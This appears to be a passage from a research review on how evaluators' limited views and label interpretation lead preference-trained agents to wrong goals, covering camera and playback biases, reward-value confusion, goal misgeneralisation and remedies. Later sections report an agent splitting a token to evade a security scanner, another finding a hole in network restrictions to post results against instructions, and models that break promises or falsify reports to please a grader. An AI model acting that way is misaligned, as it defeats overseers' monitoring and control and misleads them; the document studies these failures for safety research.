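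Tests of the idea used two small tasks and an artificial evaluator, with two settings of the evaluator's beliefs for each task. The ordinary method failed to find the best policy in all four cases, while the method that modelled the evaluator's view found it in three. In the fourth, the remaining ambiguity led it to the same deceptive policy as the ordinary method. One of the three successes was lucky, because according to the theory the labels had not determined the answer. The tests show that modelling the evaluator's view can work when the method is given the evaluator's exact beliefs, but not that anyone could obtain those beliefs from real people.

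A partial correction can also make things worse. In an example from Lang and colleagues, some reward functions that fit the labels perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the problem would. They suggest other remedies, such as combining many cheap labels from limited views with a few expensive ones from complete views, or letting evaluators question the agent about what they couldn't see.

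### Model evaluators and sampled frames

Models that label clips have the same blind spots as the camera, and those that receive only a few frames, like the three-frame evaluator described earlier, can also miss brief events.

Suppose a clip lasts two seconds and the model receives frames at 0, 1 and 2 seconds. If a collision lasts 0.2 seconds and begins at a random moment, the chance that a frame shows it is only 11%. With thirty evenly spaced frames, at least one would always show it. The model might still infer a collision from its effects, such as a cup lying on its side in the last frame, but it would usually miss a bump that leaves everything in place.

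Sampling frames at fixed points is a form of partial observation, so Lang and colleagues' reasoning should apply if the model's choices follow their assumptions. Brief collisions would usually fall between the sampled frames and rarely lower a label, so the learned reward function would tend to penalise them too little. This could happen even if the agent did not know which frames the model receives. Sampling more frames would fix this problem but not the false grasp, which looks right in every frame from that camera.

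Researchers could measure how often missing frames change a label by giving a model the same clips with different numbers of frames and from different cameras, then comparing its labels with what the simulator recorded.

### Camera angle and judgments about people

Experiments on recorded confessions suggest that a camera directs viewers' attention, and so changes how they explain behaviour they can see clearly. The theory covers only the information a camera removes.

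In *Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter and Irvine (1986) asked 24 students to judge whether a suspect had confessed under pressure. The students saw the least coercion when the camera faced the suspect, more when it showed the suspect and detective equally, and the most when it faced the detective. In a later study, 75% of people called a 30-minute confession voluntary when the camera faced the suspect, compared with 42% when it showed both equally. The bias persisted even among people who expected to justify their answer to a judge and had watched more carefully.

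Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2002), in *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, tested whether camera angle would still affect viewers' judgements in a realistic trial. They hired actors, a retired judge and two practising lawyers to re-enact a real manslaughter case, filmed the same performance of the confession with two cameras, and showed the three-hour trial to 205 people. When the camera focused on the suspect, 31% of viewers voted guilty, compared with 15% when it showed the suspect and interrogator equally. The share of guilty votes roughly doubled, although the effect was fairly small by the usual statistical standard (w = 0.19).

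The judge also warned some viewers not to let the camera angle influence them. The warnings had no significant effect, but each combination of warning and camera angle had only 14 to 32 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The experiments in *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) indicate that the bias arises while people are watching, so a warning may come too late to remove it.

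In a second experiment with 42 adults, the conviction rate was 35 percentage points lower when the camera faced the detective than with the equal view. The participants had discussed the case in groups first, so their verdicts were not independent, which weakens the evidence. Experts consider the confession in this case probably false, which would make the detective view the more accurate one. Lassiter and colleagues report the same pattern with a confession by a man whom later evidence cleared. They caution that a view of the detective might not help when nobody has pressured the suspect. New Zealand adopted the equal view as national policy in the early 1990s, and Kassin (2025) recommends recording interrogations from a "neutral" angle.

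The closest equivalent for an agent is whether its behaviour comes from its own goal or from its surroundings. If a delivery van swerves around a sheep, a camera that follows the van closely could make the swerve look as if it came from the van's own goal, even if the sheep is visible at the edge of the picture. This is a guess, since none of these experiments involved robots.

### Seeing the agent and seeing through its eyes

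Cameras mounted on a robot's head or chest may show very little of the robot, and police body cameras likewise may show very little of the officer. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019) compared body cameras with dashboard cameras in eight experiments, reported in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*. In the first, 250 people watched real police incidents and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the officer had acted intentionally. The average was 5.10 for body cameras and 5.61 for dashboard cameras, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.43). Across all the experiments, the correlation between type of footage and judged intent was 0.30. A later study, *Look there! The effect of perspective, attention, and instructions*, reports consistent results.

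Instructions to take the officer's perspective made no difference, and the gap was not significantly larger when the outcome was bad. Both results count against the explanation that viewers of body-camera footage sympathise with the wearer and want to excuse them.

Turner and colleagues found better support for a simpler explanation, that people attribute less intention to someone they can hardly see. They filmed actors doing obviously deliberate things, such as kicking over a bin. Ratings of intention averaged 4.97 when the body camera showed none of the wearer's body, 6.46 when it showed their arms or feet, and 6.40 when a separate camera showed the whole person. The first and last averages differ by about one standard deviation. Because the actions were deliberate, hiding the body made viewers' judgments less accurate. Adding the wearer's name and photograph did not help, so viewers apparently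 need to see the body move.

It is hard to say how much of this is bias. Moving arms draw attention to the actor, but they are also evidence of what the actor is doing. A viewer who can't see a leg swing has less reason to rule out an accident. Either way, clips from a robot's own camera may make its behaviour look less purposeful unless its arms are visible.

The last experiment suggests that evaluators' labels may not follow directly from their judgments of intent. Turner and colleagues asked 203 people eligible for jury service in Illinois to read a police report, and showed some of them a video of the incident. People who saw body-camera footage rated the officer's intent higher than people who only read the report (3.09 versus 2.10), yet fewer of them would have charged the officer with assault (49% versus 73%). The researchers had not expected this and could not fully explain it. A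 preference label is a decision, like the one about charges, and an evaluator's view of the agent's intent may have only a small influence on it.

### Slow motion

Playback speed changes how long an action seems to take, and so how much time the actor seems to have had to think. Caruso, Burns and Converse tested this in 2016 with surveillance footage of a real shooting. Samarrai (2016), in *Study: Video Evidence May Be Misleading*, reports that people who saw the footage in slow motion were more likely to think the shooting was premeditated. People also judged a forbidden tackle in American football as more deliberate when they saw it in slow motion.

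The researchers then simulated juries by drawing groups of 12 from their participants. According to Chicago Booth's *CBR Briefing #64*, 39 of 1,000 juries were unanimous that the man had intended to kill when they saw the footage at normal speed, compared with 150 in slow motion. Requiring unanimity magnifies small differences in individual judgments. If each juror decides independently, the figures correspond to about 76% and 85% of individuals judging that he intended to kill.

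Telling people how much real time had passed did not remove the bias, and showing them both speeds only reduced it. *Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) tested a related remedy with basketball fouls shown at full, half and quarter speed. Half of the 40 people in the main analysis saw a label stating the playback speed. The label seemed to improve their sense of how long the foul had really lasted, and they rated the fouls as less intentional overall. But their ratings of intent still rose as the video slowed down, just as they did for people without the label. Overestimating the time available therefore probably does not fully explain the bias.

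Slow motion may influence experienced viewers less. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, point out that the American football experiment used one clip and non-expert viewers. They showed 80 elite English football officials 60 incidents. Officials called the contact deliberate 53.8% of the time in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the American football result. Camera distance had no significant effect either.

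However, every clip lasted six seconds, so the quarter-speed version covered only 1.5 seconds of action and left out most of the build-up. Officials see replays this way in practice, but it means the study compared different amounts of play as well as different speeds. More usefully, slow motion also led officials to judge offences that had earned a yellow card less severely and those that had earned a red card more severely, which made the two easier to tell apart.

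A simulated robot has no natural speed that evaluators would recognise, so evaluators may find it even harder than sports fans do to tell how much a clip has been slowed. Some evidence suggests that speed affects judgements of intention even when the figures are not people. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality to Figures With Different Types of Movements?* cites an earlier finding that viewers attributed less intention to animated figures that appeared to move faster.

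Slowing a clip could also weaken the impression that the agent caused something. If one shape moves up to another and the second then moves off, people normally see the first as launching the second. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* describes the psychologist Albert Michotte's finding that this impression vanished when the shapes moved much more slowly. Viewers then said the shapes were moving independently. An evaluator who watches a robot nudge a box in slow motion might see the contact more clearly but be less inclined to see the robot as pushing the box.

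## When labels on short segments train the wrong long-run goal

Training on short clips can give an agent the wrong long-run goal in two ways. The learning program may misinterpret the evaluator's labels, for instance by treating approval of a promising position as a sign that the position is good in itself. Or the evaluator may misjudge the agent's goal, because agents with different goals can behave identically in every clip. The two problems need different remedies, because even a program that interprets every label correctly can't learn about a goal that didn't affect behaviour in the clips.

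### A promising position mistaken for a reward

People who judge clips by bootstrapped return favour clips that end in promising states. If the program assumes that they judge by partial return, it can only explain this preference by giving the promising states a reward of their own. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy show how much damage this can do, using an example with three states:

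- In the common state, the agent earns nothing. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε on each step and otherwise stays where it is.
- The stepping stone costs 1 point per step. The agent can stay there or move to the prize, and moving always works.
- The prize is worth M points. After one step there, the agent returns to the common state.

The paper's illustration sets M to 20 and ε to 1/15. With these values, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the prize. It earns 19 points every 17 steps, or 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst policy is to go to the stepping stone and stay there, losing 1 point per step forever.

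An evaluator who understands the task values the stepping stone 16.76 points above the common state, because reaching it saves an average wait of 15 steps, each worth about 1.12 points. The prize is 18.88 points above the common state, because the agent gets 20 points but uses up one step.

Suppose the evaluator compares clips of a single step, the shortest possible length. In one pair, both agents start in the common state, but one stays there and the other reaches the stepping stone. The evaluator scores the second clip 16.76 points higher. The program adds up the rewards of the states in each clip, and since both clips start in the same state, it attributes the whole difference to the stepping stone. From pairs that start on the stepping stone, it likewise learns that the prize is worth 2.12 points more than staying put. The learned rewards end up equal to the values.

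| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always try to move on | 1.12 | 2.10 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 16.76 |

An agent trained on the learned rewards will stay on the stepping stone, which is the worst policy available.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a general version for one-step clips. Suppose the evaluator judges by bootstrapped return, both clips in each pair start in the same state, and the comparisons link all the states together, directly or through other states. With unlimited labels, a program that assumes partial return then learns the value function, plus a constant. In the three-state example, this produces the worst policy whenever

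M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

With ε = 1/15, a prize of 1.08 points is enough.

No real program would learn these exact rewards. With a gap of 16.76, the evaluator would choose the common state over the stepping stone only once in about 19 million comparisons, so the program could not measure the gap from any realistic number of labels. But the failure doesn't require such precision. If the program correctly learned that the prize is worth 2.12 points more than the stepping stone, the agent would linger whenever the learned gap between the stepping stone and the common state exceeded 0.14.

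Partial confusion of reward and value can have the same effect. In the example, a mixture of 87% true reward and 13% value is enough to keep the agent on the stepping stone. With a prize of 200 points and ε = 1/100, the share of value only has to exceed about 1.5%. The paper proves that any fixed share, however small, is enough if the prize is large enough and hard enough to reach.

### Longer clips in the same example

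A longer clip can reveal that the stepping stone carries a penalty, but only if the agent spends time there. In the table's clips, the agent starts in the common state, reaches the stepping stone on the first step and stays there. The scores are relative to a clip in which the agent never leaves the common state.

| Steps in the clip | Evaluator's score | Reward credited to each step on the stepping stone |
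|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.76 | 16.76 |
| 5 | 12.76 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 7.76 | 0.78 |
| 18 | −0.24 | −0.01 |

If the program gave the prize its true reward of 20, the agent would linger on the stepping stone whenever the credit per step was above 1.25. The agent would therefore still linger if the program had learned only from the five-step clip, but not if the program had learned from the ten-step clip.

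However, a ten-step clip in which the agent reaches the stepping stone at the last moment also scores 16.76, and the program attributes all of it to a single step. When the data contain both kinds of clip, the result is a compromise that depends on how common each kind is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy say that longer segments produce a mixture of reward and value, and that severe misalignment still follows. They don't prove this for longer segments, and it probably isn't true for every length and mix of clips.

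### When the mistake does little harm

A similar mistake can be almost harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by partial return. The program then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function, which scores each action by the negative of its regret.

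The best action in any state scores 0 and every other action scores less than 0. An agent that treats these scores as rewards reaches the maximum total of 0 only by choosing a best action every time. The learned rewards and the true rewards therefore have exactly the same best policies.

In the three-state example, trying to move on has an advantage of 0 in every state. Staying has an advantage of −1.12 in the common state and −2.12 on the stepping stone. An agent given these advantages as rewards would try to reach the prize.

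The scores also make learning easier because each one shows immediately whether an action was a mistake. Researchers call this reward shaping. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, agents learned more efficiently from the learned advantage than from the true reward.

Advantage and value lead to opposite behaviour because advantage reflects changes in the agent's prospects, while value reflects how good they are. If an agent is rewarded for every improvement and penalised equally for every setback, the rewards and penalties cancel out when it moves in a circle. Rewarding only the improvements can encourage the agent to keep circling. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for getting closer to a goal, learned to circle it indefinitely.

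The difference comes partly from how the evaluators judge. If an attempt to leave the common state failed through bad luck, someone who judged by regret would score it as highly as a successful attempt, while someone who judged by bootstrapped return would prefer the successful one. But if every action has a predictable result, the two measures rank clips that start in the same state identically. The same labels can then lead to either outcome, depending on how the program assigns rewards. Knox and colleagues' program attaches rewards to actions in particular states, so it can reward arriving at the stepping stone and penalise remaining there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's program cannot make that distinction because it attaches rewards to states.

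Scoring actions isn't completely safe either, because the program only approximates the advantage. In some states the best action may score slightly above or below 0. Knox and colleagues argue that the effect then depends on loops, meaning sequences of actions that bring the agent back to where it started:

- If any loop has a positive total, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it, and will never finish the task.
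- If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish, even in tasks where it would do better to carry on.

To test this, they compared two ways of using the learned scores in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds. One agent treated the scores as rewards and maximised their total, while the other took the highest-scoring action at each step. The agents' performance differed in only 75 runs, and the loop rule correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of them.

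All the labels in these experiments came from a program that judged by regret. The researchers can't yet predict whether a learned reward function will contain a positive loop. Adding blank steps after the end of a run helped, but they warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing still often appears.

Choosing the highest-scoring action at each step would solve the problem in the three-state example. At the stepping stone, the learned reward is 16.76 for staying and 18.88 for moving to the prize, so the agent would move. It stays only if it adds up rewards over many steps. Knox and colleagues point out that developers who train chatbots on preferences often score each reply without adding up rewards over the conversation. They argue that this makes sense if the learned scores are really advantages.

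How much harm the confusion does therefore depends on several features of the task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy identify two: high-reward states are hard to revisit, and the agent can easily revisit some promising states that earn less than average. It also matters whether the reward function can distinguish making progress from being in a good position, and whether the agent maximises a long-run total.

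### Evidence from Atari and simulated robots

In Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments, agents trained on 1,400 artificial labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest this was because the learned reward function gave positive rewards to any behaviour typically followed by high reward. An evaluator's forecasts can't explain those positive rewards, because the program that produced the labels judged each clip only by the reward inside it. The neural network may have learned the association between early progress and later reward by itself.

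Human labels had a similar effect in Enduro, a racing game in which an agent rarely overtakes other cars by trying random actions. People tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent did better than one trained on the true reward with the same kind of learning algorithm. Progress was a useful guide here because a car that catches up with another can soon pass it and move on to the next.

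The same tendency trapped agents in Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 study of Atari games, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* discusses. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to get a key, after which the game ended and it could earn no more reward. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without making an arrest. It sometimes jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward was also high for nearly catching the suspect, and that would be a different error from confusing reward and value.

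Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients often begin treatment by resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A program that learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts might reward these first short successes. Since a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, the AI could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely.

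### Goals that look the same in every clip

Even a program that reads labels perfectly can train an agent to pursue the wrong goal if the clips don't distinguish that goal from the right one. In CoinRun's original training levels, the coin was always at the end, so nobody could tell, even from a whole run, whether the agent was trying to reach the coin or the end of the level.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it wherever it was. Raising that percentage strengthened the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to pursue coins anywhere when the experiment was repeated with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level.

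The original levels already varied a great deal, since a program generated a new layout for each one. But the coin was always at the end of the level, and variety helps only if it separates the goals an agent might have, such as getting the coin and reaching the end.

Variety in clips can also help an evaluator identify an agent's goal. Suppose an agent trying to get the coin would miss a displaced coin 10% of the time, and one trying to reach the end of the level would miss it 90% of the time. An evaluator who starts out undecided and sees the agent miss one displaced coin can be 90% confident that it is trying to reach the end of the level. A second miss in another level raises this to about 99%. Ten thousand clips from ordinary levels, where both agents would behave the same way, would leave the evaluator at 50%, however long each clip was.

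But random sampling could easily miss the few levels with a displaced coin, and a clip from one of them still has to show the moment the agent reaches the coin.

Another experiment in the 2021 paper shows that different goals can produce the same behaviour. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more to it than shape. Its training runs could not have revealed this, because the only target had been both yellow and a line.

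Another agent earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Like the agent on the stepping stone, it treated a means as an end. But its reward function had never rewarded it for collecting keys, so correcting the reward function would not have helped.

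### Making possible goals conflict

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) connects CoinRun to a problem with language models. Developers often train these models with a grader, an automated process that scores their outputs. A model might learn to do what users and developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

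When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that has the developers' goal. More varied training may not solve this problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that correctly anticipates the grader will score well in any new situation, so training won't penalise its strategy. If an agent trained to collect a coin has instead learned to run to the end of the level, designers can move the coin so that this behaviour earns less reward, but they can't create a training task in which successfully pursuing reward does.

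The researchers' solution was to change what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and staff memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and another party preferred the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed.

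The documents had to describe both parties. In preliminary tests where the documents described only one party's preferences, models sometimes inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but then needed that tool to complete its work. Some documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Others described the reverse. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and ran about 300 attempts in each condition.

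| Version of the model | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the bottom-right condition, the late version kept its promise in 91% of attempts, and an evaluator who saw only that condition might have concluded that it valued honesty. The other condition suggests that much of this honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to avoid negative consequences, showed the same pattern.

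The differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute figures. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other kinds of task, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to its training, because they built it from a model that already leaned towards the grader. They also tested two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. That training widened the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in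 the other.

The method needs access to the model's training, so an evaluator who has only a set of clips can't use it. Models can also detect that a choice between a grader and a user is a test, and adjust their answers. Training the beliefs into a model makes such detection less likely than stating them in the instructions, but may not prevent it.

### Agents that work for hours or days

Some language models now work by themselves for long periods, writing and running code. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that checking individual actions is not enough to track what such an agent is aiming at over its whole trajectory.

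In one incident, an agent assigned a problem to solve tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that grants access. The agent then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself. If the fragments had appeared forty actions apart, no ten-action segment would have contained both.

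However, the agent openly said that it was getting around the scanner, in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning. An evaluator with the full record could have read this, but one who saw only a short clip of the agent's actions might have missed it.

In another incident, the agent had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's rules called for posting them on a public website. The agent spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions on its internet access, found one and posted the results publicly. An evaluator who saw only the final step would see an agent following the benchmark's rules. To recognize the problem, the evaluator would have to know about the Slack instruction.

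An agent's goal may also change during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that goals can shift gradually, with only subtle changes in behaviour. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember improved their behaviour. An evaluator who correctly infers an agent's goal from the first hour of a run could therefore still be wrong about its goal in the tenth.

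OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops and can stop the agent. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor. OpenAI gives no figures, and success on past incidents doesn't show how well the monitor would detect new kinds of misbehaviour. Unlike a preference label, the monitor checks for signs that an agent is breaking a rule, which can be easier than working out everything the agent is trying to achieve.

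### Feedback after the consequences

Evaluators can rely less on forecasts by waiting until the results are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that helped people choose products. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have to ask the chatbot which models had it. Someone who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation has to predict whether the purchase will be satisfactory, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by exaggerating.

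The researchers trained one chatbot on preferences given straight after the conversation and another on preferences given after a simulated outcome, such as the customer discovering that the television wasn't 8K. A language model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and gave the preferences. With immediate feedback, the customers' satisfaction rose during training while their actual results got worse.

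The researchers then recruited 200 people to try the chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs, and buyers could return the item. The researchers also scored each choice. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

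| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 64% | 23% |

People who judged only the conversation rated the chatbots almost equally, although one led to much worse choices. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, ratings before the outcome had no significant correlation with the quality of the choice. (The last row uses "regret" in its everyday sense, based on whether buyers kept the item or returned it.)

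The experiment is fairly strong evidence that hindsight helps when consequences soon become clear. But participants chose from a few fixed questions and received prewritten answers, so their exchanges were simpler than a normal conversation. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages.

They argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot can't make its outcomes look better by misleading the customer. The simulator that makes the forecast doesn't need to see the conversation. But if the simulator always overrated a certain product, a chatbot could still learn to recommend it.

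Hindsight also does not stop a program from treating value as reward. In the three-state example, suppose the evaluator compares every kind of step and knows everything the current agent does afterwards, and the program learns from scratch on new labels in each round. While the agent lingers on the stepping stone, arriving there looks bad to the evaluator, so the agent learns from the new labels to go for the prize. Once it does, arriving at the stepping stone looks good again, and the agent learns from the next labels to linger. The shopping experiment avoided this problem because each customer's interaction ended after one purchase.

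### Evaluators' reasons

Another remedy is to ask evaluators why they prefer a clip. Hwang and colleagues developed ReCouPLe, which uses short written reasons to work out which feature of a clip mattered. A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers that defines a direction in an abstract space. The program represents each clip in the same space and splits it into a part along this direction and a part unrelated to it. Training then encourages the program to explain the preference with the part along the direction. In a simplified example, with tidier directions than occur in practice, one axis might stand for size and another for colour. A clip at (2, 3) with the reason "the cube is larger" would then split into (2, 0) and (0, 3).

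They tested the method in simulations where a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube was always the same colour. They then swapped the colours and checked whether the reward function still scored the right clip higher. When they trained on two tasks together, accuracy on picking up the larger cube was 60% without reasons, 82% with them, and 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons. But in a set of four tasks, adding reasons lowered accuracy on pulling the larger cube from 91% to 86%. Results also varied between two versions of the method.

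A program generated all the preferences and reasons, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people's own explanations, which might be vague, incomplete or wrong.

Evaluators' reasons for their preferences might help separate means from ends, but only if evaluators distinguish the two. An evaluator might honestly say they prefer a clip "because the agent reached the ladder", and that reason could make the program value the ladder even more. It would be more useful to ask whether the evaluator would still prefer the clip if the agent never got the key.

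Reasons are less helpful when the evaluator has misread the agent. Suppose an evaluator prefers a CoinRun clip "because the agent went for the coin", when the agent was actually heading for the end of the level. That reason explains what the evaluator wants and would help a program learn to reward coins, but it wouldn't reveal the agent's goal.

### Adding labels on whole runs

Designers could also combine many labels on short clips with a few on whole runs. None of the studies above tests this combination, but the three-state example suggests it could catch errors that short clips miss. Over 170 steps, an agent that stays on the stepping stone loses 170 points, while one that completes ten average rounds earns 190. An evaluator who saw both runs would choose the second. The reward function learned from one-step clips gives the first run about 2,850 points and the second about 356, so a single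 comparison of the two runs would expose the error.

It is less certain that that comparison would correct the error. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the penalty for predicting the label so badly is about 2,494, which would push the program strongly towards changing its rewards. But if the program allows for a 10% chance that the evaluator answered at random, as Christiano and colleagues' program does, the penalty can't exceed 3.0. The program could then treat the label as a mistake, and thousands of labels on short clips could easily outweigh it.

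It would be safer to keep some labels on whole runs out of training and use them as a check. If the reward function predicts labels on short clips well but labels on whole runs badly, it may have learned value instead of reward. Designers could then use a model that estimates the two separately.

Whole trajectories take much longer to judge than short segments. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole trajectories, with less than ten times as much human time. Each comparison of whole trajectories therefore took more than ten times as long on average. The difference would be far greater for an agent that works for several days, and evaluators would probably need a summary or a monitor.

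Labeling whole runs would not solve the CoinRun problem either. A two-second clip from a level where the coin has been moved would be more useful.
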